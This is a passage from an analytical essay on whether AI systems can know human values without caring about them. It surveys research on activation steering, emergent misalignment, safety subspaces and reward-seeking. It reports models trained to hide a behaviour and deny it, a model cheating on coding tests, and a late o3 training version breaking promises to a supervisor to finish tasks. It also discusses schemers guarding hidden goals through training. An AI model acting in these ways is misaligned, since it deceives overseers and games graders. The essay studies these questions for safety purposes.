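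The experiment doesn't test the first condition. To test it, the researchers would have to let the edited model act, perhaps by running a watch shop where it could sell counterfeits. If the moral direction also controlled the model's choices, reversing it might produce a dealer that appraises watches accurately but cheats its customers. If the direction affected only the model's judgements, the dealer would remain honest but give strange answers about ethics. Cho and colleagues leave the link between these representations and models' choices as a question for future work.

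### What steering a trait costs in knowledge

Honesty and compassion are closer to goals than moral ratings are, because they affect what a model does. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered Llama-3.3-70B towards each. They first used malicious system prompts (background instructions) to make the model behave badly. One prompt cast the model as an assistant that had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw, and told it to deflect the user's questions about the mistake. Another made it dismissive towards people in distress.

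They compared three ways of steering. The uniform method adds the same vector to the activations for every token (a word or piece of a word). The other two act on a token only if its activation vector lies on the wrong side of a boundary between honest and dishonest activations (or compassionate and dismissive ones). The target method moves the vector to a fixed point on the honest or compassionate side. The mirror method moves it across the boundary by a distance that depends on how far from the boundary it started.

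The researchers also gave the steered model MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The model scored 82.2 per cent without steering. The table's honesty and compassion scores are ratings from 0 to 100 given by a second model.

| Condition | Honesty | MMLU, honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU, compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompt only | 24 | | 25 | |
| Uniform steering | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
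| Target steering | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror steering | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | | 81 | |

The loss of knowledge depends on the method as well as the trait. Target steering towards honesty lowered the exam score by 16 points, while mirror steering towards compassion lowered it by a tenth of a point and still produced most of the change in behaviour. At stronger settings than those in the table, uniform steering towards compassion lowered the score to below 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four options.

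The best of these results is weaker evidence for the second condition than it appears, because the mirror method acts only on tokens on the wrong side of the boundary, and an exam question about chemistry may contain few of them. A high score could mean that the knowledge survived the edit, or that the method changed very little during the exam. Herbster and colleagues trace the target method's poor result under honesty steering to neutral tokens that happened to fall on the dishonest side, which supports the second explanation. Asking factual questions during the conversations in which the steering is active would be a better test.

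Any loss in scores lasts only as long as the steering, because steering leaves the weights unchanged. A steered model that fails the exam still has the knowledge in its weights but can't use it until the steering stops.

Herbster and colleagues tested the first condition by using the same honesty direction in different settings. In one, several copies of the model played Among Us, a game in which two impostors have to lie to the rest of the crew. When the researchers steered only the impostors towards honesty, the crew's win rate rose from 49 per cent to 95 per cent with the target method and to 80 per cent with the mirror method. They attribute the rise to honesty rather than worse play because, they say, neither method measurably reduced the model's abilities. That is hard to accept for the target method, which had lowered the same model's exam score by 16 points, so the mirror method's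 result is better evidence.

Even so, the impostors that lost at Among Us may still have been trying to win, but without lying, so their losses don't show that they had a new goal. Honesty is partly a restriction on how a system pursues its goals, and steering can add that restriction without changing the goals.

Another of their tests bears on the third condition. It used models that other researchers had trained to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. An investigating AI agent discovered the behaviour about 42 to 44 per cent of the time without steering, and 83 to 91 per cent of the time when it could steer the model towards honesty. The information about the behaviour was already in the weights, and the steered model apparently used it to give answers that it had previously avoided. This comes close to meeting the third condition, since knowledge that the model had used to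 conceal the behaviour became available for disclosing it.

### Cheaper edits and wider side effects

Steering also has a simpler alternative, which is to ask the model in a prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods for making two versions of Gemma 2 bring up a chosen concept. The methods included a written prompt, retraining and many forms of steering. The paper measured how clearly the concept came through on a scale from 0 to 2. It also gave each method a single score for eleven kinds of damage, including losses in general knowledge, mathematics, fluency and safety.

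Every steering method that had a stronger effect than the prompt also did more damage overall. Stronger steering generally did more damage. In the smaller model, one of the strongest methods raised the concept score by 1.31 points and lowered the relevance of the answers by 0.48 on a similar scale. The prompt raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by only 0.11.

Bringing up a concept isn't a goal in any serious sense, but the comparison helps in interpreting failed edits. If a sentence of instructions achieves nearly the same change with a fraction of the damage, most of the damage from steering must come from the method, so that damage is a poor measure of how tightly the model's goals and knowledge depend on each other.

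Yang and colleagues also tested whether the effects carried over from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, which is a mild version of the first condition. The models usually expressed the concept about as well as in English. But for 11 of the 13 methods they compared in the smaller model, relevance fell more in the new languages, so testing only in English would have underestimated this side effect.

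Steering one behaviour also changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours, such as showing initiative or admitting uncertainty, affected all the others in three open models. Between a third and a half of the pairs showed a reliable effect. The typical effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, whereas steering in random directions changed scores by less than 0.01.

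The side effects often depended on which of two behaviours the researchers steered. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with reliable effects both ways, 18 to 26 per cent had opposite signs like this. The angle between two steering directions cannot predict these opposite effects, because it is the same whichever behaviour is steered. The best measure of similarity explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a change passes through later layers to a readout for the other behaviour. They correctly predicted whether a large side effect would be an increase or a decrease 68 to 78 per cent of the time.

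These are effects of one behaviour on another, so they don't test whether knowledge stays intact, but they show how hard it is to be sure what an experimenter has changed. A single pattern, in which answers become longer and more helpful or shorter and plainer, accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in the effects. If steering towards some goal also makes answers terse, a model may seem to have lost knowledge that its answers simply leave out.

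### Models misaligned by narrow training

Changing a model's weights can also make it behave badly. After training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, some models start to behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This raises the question of whether values and knowledge are separable enough that such a model keeps its knowledge of what is true and what people consider right.

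Herbster and colleagues produced the effect by training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 per cent, and the model's score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. MASK tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs that it states elsewhere, not just whether its answers are true. A lower score is therefore a sign of more lying rather than more ignorance, since a model must still have a belief in order to contradict it.

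The researchers then steered the misaligned model along the honesty direction they had found before the training. Its honesty score rose to 79.4 per cent with the target method and 74.6 per cent with the mirror method, well above where it had started. The researchers conclude that the training did not rotate the direction. However, more than 20 per cent of the model's answers on the other test were still misaligned. Steering restored honesty completely but general good behaviour only partly, which suggests that the training had changed more than one thing.

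This tests the first condition twice, when the bad training spread to new topics and when the steering worked on a model with different weights. It leaves the second open, because none of these figures measures general knowledge or moral judgement. The direct test would give the model the same exam and the same moral questions before and after its bad training.

Cho and colleagues suspect that emergent misalignment and the confusion between kinds of value have a common source, which such a test could check. They think the bad training alters or flips one of the model's overlapping value directions, and the effect spreads because the others lie close to it. If a flip of this kind affects judgement, the misaligned model should rate cruel actions as better than it used to, and its ratings of grammar or price might shift too. If the training changes only what the model pursues, the model should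 still condemn the things it does, which would be an example of knowing that something is bad without caring.

### Safety and new skills in the same weights

If safe behaviour had its own directions in the weights, engineers could protect those directions while retraining a model for anything else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five models from the Llama and Qwen families. They calculated how alignment training had changed each model's weights, and took the most important directions of that change as a candidate "safety subspace".

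They then retrained the aligned models on 20,000 maths problems or on about 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay inside the candidate subspace. This preserved both the harmfulness and the gain in maths better than keeping the part along random directions did, whereas a subspace specific to safety should have preserved only the harmfulness. When they trained models on a mixture with 20 per cent harmful examples and removed the part of the weight change inside the subspace, both harmfulness and the gain in maths fell.

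A third experiment compared the directions of the weight changes. The change from harmful training overlapped more with the change from maths training than with the change from alignment training, even though harmful training and alignment training both affect safety, in opposite ways. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is "highly entangled with the general learning components of the model".

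This is weaker evidence against the second condition than it sounds, because it concerns learning. The ability that suffered was skill at maths problems, which the retraining was improving at the time. The experiments show that a model can acquire a new skill and a new harmful tendency through the same directions in its weights. The researchers used MMLU to check separately whether models kept what they already knew. In two Qwen models, scores stayed at about 61 to 62 per cent and 64 to 65 per cent however much of the weight change the researchers removed. Over the same range of removal, the smaller model's harmfulness after mixed training varied modestly, from about 1.6 to 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, while its general knowledge stayed about the same.

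Some of their figures are also weak evidence that the candidate subspace has a little to do with safety in particular. For Llama 2 7B, the leading half of the directions preserved 52 per cent of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 21 to 25 per cent for random directions. For maths, the figures were 60 and 50 per cent, so the subspace's advantage was much larger for harm. But in Llama 3.2 1B the two advantages were about the same, and the harm and maths scales measure such different things that I wouldn't put much weight on this.

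The researchers also compared activations and found that maths prompts and harmful prompts activated overlapping sets of directions. Sometimes they overlapped more with each other than two sets of harmful prompts did. But this measure can miss differences that an edit relies on. If two sets of prompts each use 100 directions and share 99 of them, their overlap is at least 99 per cent, although the remaining direction might distinguish them perfectly. Two sets of activations at opposite ends of a single line would overlap by 100 per cent, but a simple probe could still tell them apart.

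Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along one direction can control refusal in a given model, but they doubt that such directions form a stable subspace that is specific to safety and survives retraining. Herbster's honesty direction did survive one round of bad training, though honesty is only one part of safety.

### Changing beliefs about what earns reward

Good behaviour in training doesn't reveal which goal produced it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level. While the coin was at the right-hand end, both goals led to the same actions. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still found its way through the level but ignored the coin. The agent had skill without the intended goal,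 but the experiment didn't fully test any of the three conditions. The researchers moved the coin but didn't change the agent's goal, so we don't know whether its skills would have served a goal of collecting coins.

Højmark and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models, but change a belief instead of moving a coin. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. A model that tries to please its users and one that tries to please the grader will act alike as long as the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain style of code and users dislike it, and the other learned the reverse. They then compared how often each copy used the style:

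gap = R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

R is the share of programs written in that style. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Each copy acquired its beliefs by training on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what the grader and the users wanted. The documents didn't describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The two preferences had to conflict because a model that learned only one of them tended to infer that everyone else shared it.

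This tests separability in reverse, by changing a belief instead of a goal. It also resembles the third condition, because the model has to use new information to pursue a goal it already had.

The researchers applied the test to four stages of a reinforcement learning run, without safety training, for OpenAI's model o3. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against European law, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

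In another experiment, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows the percentage of the time it broke the promise. In each case, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Belief about the grader | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| It rewards finishing the task | 40 | 87 |
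| It rewards honesty | 24 | 9 |

The same pair of beliefs made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. The natural explanation is that training had changed how the model acted on a belief about the grader, and so had changed something like a goal. A difference in beliefs can't easily explain the increase, since the earlier and later versions learned from the same documents. In the coding experiments, Højmark and colleagues also examined whether later versions had absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and found that these possibilities didn't adequately explain the trend.

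The late version combined its new belief about the grader with an existing tendency to do whatever earns reward, and this changed how often it broke promises. That is quite unlike the behaviour of an agent that has stored a single value for each action. If training had only given the model a habit of finishing tasks, the new belief would have made little difference to how often it broke promises. At least in this setting, further training seems to have made the model's aim easier to distinguish from its beliefs about how to achieve it.

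The researchers checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and the test usually identified each model's aim. The exception was the model trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader in three of four kinds of task. They also tested a model that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. It favoured the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The cheating model still cheated after learning the new beliefs, which is some evidence that the documents had not changed its goal.

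Højmark and colleagues didn't compare the models before and after the documents on a broad range of unrelated tasks, so the belief edits may have had other effects. One reason to suspect other effects is that each set of documents made the early version of o3 break its promise much less often than before. They suspect this happened because both sets contained so much about honesty and keeping promises.

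## Which kind of entanglement the argument needs

The conclusion of the numbered argument covers all neural networks, so one network that clearly kept its goal apart from its knowledge would refute it. OpenAI's o3 comes close to being such a network, since late in training it combined a new belief about the grader with an existing aim. But no experiment has tested all three conditions of functional separability in the same model. Identifying which step of the argument fails would also be useful, because a better version might avoid the mistake.

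The first step of the argument is that networks mix goal-related and factual content in the same units, so no part of a network holds only goals or only knowledge. Whether this follows depends on what counts as a part. It does follow if a part is a single neuron and every neuron is mixed. But the next step is that a system can know human values without caring about them only if it has separate parts for goals and knowledge, and it is hard to see why caring would require its own neurons.

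If "part" instead means any direction in a layer's activations or any component of its weights, the next step is easier to believe, but the inference fails. Both neurons in the delivery robot's layer were mixed, for example, yet one direction carried only the goal. The argument seems convincing only if "part" means a neuron in one step and something much broader in the next.

An agent that stores only the value of each action lacks a separate goal even if none of its neurons are mixed. To show that a network has no separate goal, researchers should therefore look for stored action values instead of counting polysemantic neurons.

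### One list, two uses

The claim that knowing without caring requires separate parts is too strong even on the broader meaning of "part". *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) begins with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory of what someone has bought. If the list and the bag don't match, the bag is wrong in the first case and the list is wrong in the second. Millikan calls the first use directive and the second descriptive. The words may be identical in both cases, and the paper is a shopping list because of how someone uses it, not because of any part of it.

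A network could use a representation of human values to help people or to exploit them. Suppose two automated sales assistants both represent how much a customer would regret each possible purchase. One steers customers away from purchases they would regret, while the other uses the same numbers to predict who will want a refund and delays them until the deadline has passed. An engineer who examined only the layer that represents regret might find no difference between the two. They must differ elsewhere, perhaps in how later layers turn regret into a choice. But that difference could be spread over thousands of weights that also do other work, so neither assistant needs a part that holds only its goal.

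Interpretationism requires even less of a system's internal structure. It holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, note that this view doesn't require each belief or intention to have its own neuron or other specific inner correlate. On this view, a system knows human values without caring about them if the best explanation of its behaviour is that it predicts people's values accurately and pursues something else.

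*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) also examines a model's internal representations, along with its dispositions to act. But a model could represent human values without being disposed to promote them, whether or not it stored its goals separately from its knowledge.

A con artist can know exactly what a victim cares about without caring about it, even though human brains also contain neurons with mixed selectivity. So knowing without caring probably doesn't require unmixed neurons. Psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by a lack of empathy and remorse, is a more disputed example, because some researchers have claimed that psychopathic people don't understand moral wrongs. *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* tested 109 imprisoned offenders on telling moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Total psychopathy scores did not predict their performance,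 but IQ and some facets of psychopathy did. The study concludes that the data are insufficient to infer that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong. This removes an objection to the example, but it doesn't prove that such people know what is wrong and don't care.

A weaker, more plausible requirement is that a system can know human values without caring about them only if its knowledge and goals can differ in a way that affects what it does. To reach its conclusion, the argument would then have to show that they can't differ in this way, which is a claim about functions, not neurons.

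### Four conclusions

People who say a network's goals and knowledge are entangled may have any of four conclusions in mind, and each depends on different assumptions.

| Conclusion | What it requires | A case where it might hold |
|---|---|---|
| It makes no sense to say that the system knows but doesn't care | Inseparable functions: no available intervention changes the goal and leaves the knowledge intact and usable | An agent that stores only a value for each action |
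| Training can't redirect the system by a small change to its goal | Entanglement in the weights, relative to the updates that training makes | A system like Bob, whose compassion affects how well he works |
| We can't find or edit the goal | Our tools fail | A separate goal that is active on every input |
| Goals don't explain what the system does | Talk of goals only summarises behaviour | A heater on a timer, which an observer might describe as wanting the house warm by seven |

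The first conclusion is the one that the numbered argument needs, but most published discussion concerns the other three.

### Changing a goal by small steps

Training changes a network in small steps, each of which reduces some error. Suppose L_g measures how badly a network pursues a new goal, and L_k measures how badly it answers factual questions. The gradient ∇L_g lists how fast the first error grows as each weight increases, and ∇L_k does the same for the second. A training step on the goal changes the weights by −η∇L_g, where η is a small number. To a first approximation, this changes the factual error by

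ΔL_k ≈ −η ∇L_k · ∇L_g

If the gradients are perpendicular, the step doesn't change the factual error. If their dot product is negative, the network gets worse at facts as it gets better at pursuing the goal. For example, if a network has two weights, a gradient of (1, 0) for the goal and (−0.6, 0.8) for the facts, and η = 0.1, the step reduces the goal error by 0.1 and raises the factual error by 0.06.

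This kind of entanglement depends on how the engineer trains the network. If the engineer trained on both errors at once, the combined gradient would be (0.4, 0.8), and both errors would fall by 0.04. The entanglement would then slow the change in goal but not prevent it.

Messy goal-directedness creates another obstacle. Training could easily turn a well-behaved AI into a schemer if a slight change to its goal redirected all of its abilities and so earned more reward. Carlsmith doubts that this would happen in a messy system, because the AI's habits and tastes would still suit the old goal. The change might then earn no extra reward, in which case training would not continue in that direction.

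The same obstacle could hinder a developer trying to correct a bad goal. But small changes to the training examples sometimes have a large effect. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* discusses the game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem. However, this small change to the examples may have changed the weights a lot, so it doesn't show that the agent's goal was separate from its skills.

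### Whether a hidden goal would survive training

Entanglement in the weights also affects whether an AI could protect a goal by pretending not to have it. A schemer behaves well in training so that it can pursue its real goal later, which works only if the goal survives training. Carlsmith calls this assumption the goal-guarding hypothesis in *Aiming at reward-on-the-episode as part of a power-motivated instrumental strategy*. Its extreme version, the crystallization hypothesis, is that an AI's goal stops changing once the AI is trying to get as much reward as it can. On this hypothesis, the AI's abilities are already directed in the best way for earning reward, so training improves the abilities without changing the goal.

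Carlsmith doubts that this would be true of a messy system. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to spend on good causes. Meanwhile, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain, making them more likely to repeat what they did when the stacking went better than expected, and less likely when it went worse. If goals crystallized, the altruist would come back with the same values and great skill at stacking bricks. It seems more likely that they would have learned to love good stacking and to be revolted by bad stacking.

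He also adapts his factory farm story. If the machine spent decades adjusting an animal rights activist to work more efficiently, the activist would probably become less sensitive to the animals nearby but might still donate the money at the end.

A clean system has a different problem, which Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace. An AI that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to make staples could both behave perfectly in training to gain power later. They would earn the same reward, so the slope of the error between the two goals would be zero, and nothing in the reward would prevent training from turning one into the other. Other pressures, such as a penalty on large weights, could then move the goal.

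A looser version of the hypothesis allows the AI's goals to change somewhat. An AI that wants paperclips might still find it worthwhile to behave well if training would only make it want blue paperclips, because blue paperclips are still paperclips. Carlsmith isn't sure how large the changes would be, but he suspects that if goals keep changing at all, strong training pressure would probably change them a lot.

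If he is right about messy systems, entanglement makes a hidden goal harder to preserve, but human values wouldn't necessarily replace it. The altruist in the desert comes to care about bricks because the machine rewards stacking. Training would similarly draw an AI towards whatever it rewards, which may differ from what people value.

### Why messy agents can still be dangerous

Messiness might also make scheming less likely to arise. A schemer behaves well only because it calculates that doing so will bring it power, so it must be ready to stop when that changes. Habits that training had fixed too firmly would make stopping harder. Carlsmith therefore suspects that scheming requires somewhat cleaner goal-directedness than ordinary helpfulness does. He gives the example of AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. It adapts to many situations in ways that help it win,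 but it would have to be much more goal-directed to play well as part of a long-term plan to gain power.

This is a reason to doubt one route to disaster, but it doesn't show that messy systems are safe, since people have messy goals and still seek power. Carlsmith uses the story of Bob and Fred to question whether a schemer would do as well in training as an AI without ulterior motives. But he notes that many people work well for purposes that have nothing to do with the work, such as spies in governments they despise and altruists who work in hedge funds to give the money away. Bob's compassion holds him back on a factory farm because the job keeps triggering it, but it might not affect his performance at a hedge fund. Similarly, an AI's old habits might reveal or obstruct a new goal in some tasks and make no difference in others.

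### Goals that tools can't find

The claim that we can't find or edit a system's goal could be true without any entanglement. A network might store its goal in a separate set of weights that researchers don't know how to identify, much as Ramsey, Stich and Garon conceded that a network might store its beliefs in a hidden code. Better tools could then make the claim false without any change to the network. An engineer who can't find any trace of a goal inside a model might also still be able to change what it pursues by adding a sentence to its prompt.

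Sometimes the difficulty is that researchers haven't specified what they are looking for. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, consider a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese in a maze. It might want that particular piece, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Whether researchers watch behaviour or train classifiers on a system's activations, they have to decide which of these counts as the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement only shows how well a chosen formal model fits the system.

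Their examples show that a claim about a goal must be specific, but we can answer many specific questions by experiment. If the mouse goes just as eagerly to a piece of bread, it doesn't want only cheese. Functional separability requires only comparisons like this, because an engineer can check whether an edit changed the mouse's choice between bread and cheese without determining everything else it wants.

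### Whether goals explain behaviour

The conclusion that goals don't explain behaviour comes from a dispute about how likely scheming is. One argument holds that training will probably produce schemers, because many more goals lead to scheming than to sincere good behaviour. Belrose and Pope object that a similar argument would predict that neural networks fail on new data, because far more functions fit only the training examples than fit the new data as well. Networks usually do well on new data.

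One could reply that we should count goals rather than functions, because behaviour follows from goals. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks we should treat possibilities as equally likely only for the variables that are most basic in explaining the others. Belrose and Pope reject the view that goals are basic in this way, which they call goal realism. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. On this view, a network learns many heuristics that different contexts trigger, and people may or may not describe the resulting behaviour as the pursuit of a goal.

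Their case has two main supports. First, Millidge argues that separate, reusable goals require a lot of resources, and training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from modules. Second, reductionists claim that even an explicit objective inside a system need not be the system's goal.

Belrose and Pope illustrate the second point with an imaginary system for planning hospital operations. A language model proposes plans, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Its goal could be described as avoiding lawsuits. If the language model proposed an enormous number of plans, Belrose and Pope would expect the winner to be one that fools the classifier, such as a plan in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than a clever plot to blackmail the hospital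 into cancelling all surgery.

The classifier in this example is a separate part, so an engineer could replace it with one that estimates costs without changing the language model's knowledge. Belrose and Pope still deny that the classifier's objective has to be the system's goal. Their conclusion doesn't depend on entanglement, so the geometry of a network's features can't show whether they are right.

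### Replies to goal reductionism

Critics have questioned both supports. Training a system as a whole doesn't prevent it from developing modules. Evolution selected whole organisms, for instance, and they still developed separate hearts and lungs.

One commenter also argued that something like a goal slot could arise because it compresses what a network has to store. The argument starts from general-purpose search, which is any process that takes in a wide range of problems and returns a plan for each. Large problems often contain smaller ones of the same kind. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle might pass through Sacramento, and a procedure that can find the whole route can also find each leg. Even a system with one final goal can therefore benefit from a procedure that accepts many goals.

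A single general procedure may also take fewer parameters to store than a long list of special ones. The remaining parameters are free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement the general procedure, and training is more likely to find one. This is also a common explanation of why large networks do well on new data, a success that Belrose and Pope cite against the counting argument. If the explanation applies to search, that success would be a reason to expect networks to separate goals from planning.

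The argument is informal, and the commenter doubted that the architectures of the time favoured such search inside the network. One of the essay's authors replied that nobody had defined "search" rigorously enough to show that it compresses anything, and that search inside a network would almost always be harmless. Still, the commenter identified a benefit of separation to weigh against the drawbacks Millidge describes. *Orthogonality is expensive* leaves open how quickly those drawbacks grow as systems become more general.

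The reductionist support is also weaker than it looks. Belrose and Pope argue that an agent's goal can't change without a change in its behaviour in some possible situation, and they take this as a sign that behaviour is more basic. But a thermostat's setting also can't change without affecting when the heating comes on in some weather, and the setting still explains why the heating is on. A reductionist could also reduce goals to inner mechanisms instead of behaviour. For example, when someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there, a thought about New York helps cause the purchase.

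Belrose later wrote that they didn't mean to deny that some AIs "will be well-described as having goals". *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) takes a similar position but, unlike Belrose and Pope, would still give a little weight to arguments that count goals. It compares talk of an AI's goals to a flat map, on which Greenland can look almost as large as Africa. Describing a complex mind by its goals leaves out much of its structure, and different descriptions make different outcomes look likely.

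Reductionism doesn't remove the distinction between knowing and caring. Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies but would do just as well snapping at small black dots, as long as most of the dots are flies. They deny that the frog has a precise inner goal that settles which it aims at. They think training only needs to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter.

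But systems sometimes meet other situations. The agent in the coin game behaved as its designers wanted until someone moved the coin. A reductionist can say that "run to the right" describes its behaviour better than "collect the coin". The reductionist can likewise say that an AI knows what people value, because its predictions about them are accurate, but doesn't care, because "promote what people value" describes its behaviour poorly.

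### Rebuilding the argument on inseparable functions

The argument could drop the claim about neurons and start from functions instead:

1. In some network, no available intervention can change what the system pursues and leave its knowledge of human values intact and usable.
2. If so, knowing human values and caring about them are the same thing in that network.
3. So if the network knows human values, it cares about them.

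The first step would be very hard to establish because it requires ruling out every available intervention. But some agents store only values, so we can ask what would follow if the first step were true of a system that understood people well.

Millikan describes representations that would suit this argument. When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks to it. The call leads straight to action. The chicks presumably don't first form the belief that food is there, recall that they want to eat, and work out what to do. Millikan calls a representation like this, which both describes where the food is and directs the chicks to it, a pushmi-pullyu representation. If a network represented human needs only in this way, registering that someone needed help would already be the start of helping them.

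However, a description can be inseparably linked to any action. A fox might respond to the hen's call as directly as the chicks do, but it would come to eat the birds. Similarly, a network could be unable to register that someone is vulnerable without starting to exploit them.

Millikan also thinks that storing facts with no immediate use requires a more advanced kind of representation, which describes the world without directing action. To act on such facts, an animal has to combine them with its goals by reasoning. An AI that understands human values well can use that knowledge for many things besides acting on those values, such as predicting an election or writing a convincing villain, so its knowledge probably doesn't consist only of representations like the hen's call.

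In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that adding Millikan's claim about simple representations to the core of theories like hers implies that all representations both describe and direct. This difficulty for her account also affects its use here. If Artiga is right, a con artist's representation of a victim's fears directs something too, so having both roles would not by itself be evidence of caring.

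The second step of the rebuilt argument has a further problem, because two things can be impossible to change separately without being the same thing. The temperature and pressure of the gas in a sealed, rigid tank rise and fall together, but they are different quantities, and we can't tell from the link alone whether the pressure is high. To infer that a system cares about human values from the fact that it knows them, we would need a law connecting more knowledge of those values with more pursuit of them. Such a law would be a claim about what training produces and would need its own evidence.

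Suppose two systems each store one number for every action, equal to the money it brings in plus a weight times people's approval of it. The weight is 1 in the first system and 0.1 in the second. Returning a lost wallet costs 2 units of money and has an approval of 5, while keeping it gains 2 units and has an approval of −5.

| Action | Stored value, first system | Stored value, second system |
|---|---|---|
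| Return the wallet | 3 | −1.5 |
| Keep the wallet | −3 | 1.5 |

The first system returns the wallet and the second keeps it, even though their functions are equally mixed. Both have combined approval and money into one number, and neither can recover the approval from that number.

It would be odd to say that either system knows what people approve of, since neither could answer a question about it. If the second system also stored information about what people approve of somewhere else, it could answer such questions accurately, but the part that chooses its actions still wouldn't use that information. Under the definition of functional separability, this is one way a goal and knowledge can be inseparable, because the knowledge is intact but doesn't reach the part that chooses actions. It is also a clear example of knowing what people value without caring very much about it.

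If a system stores only the combined numbers, we have to rephrase the question of whether it knows without caring. We can ask which outcomes the system brings about, and what it does when people's approval conflicts with money. These questions have answers even if nothing inside the system corresponds to a separate belief or goal, and the answers differ for the two systems with the wallet.
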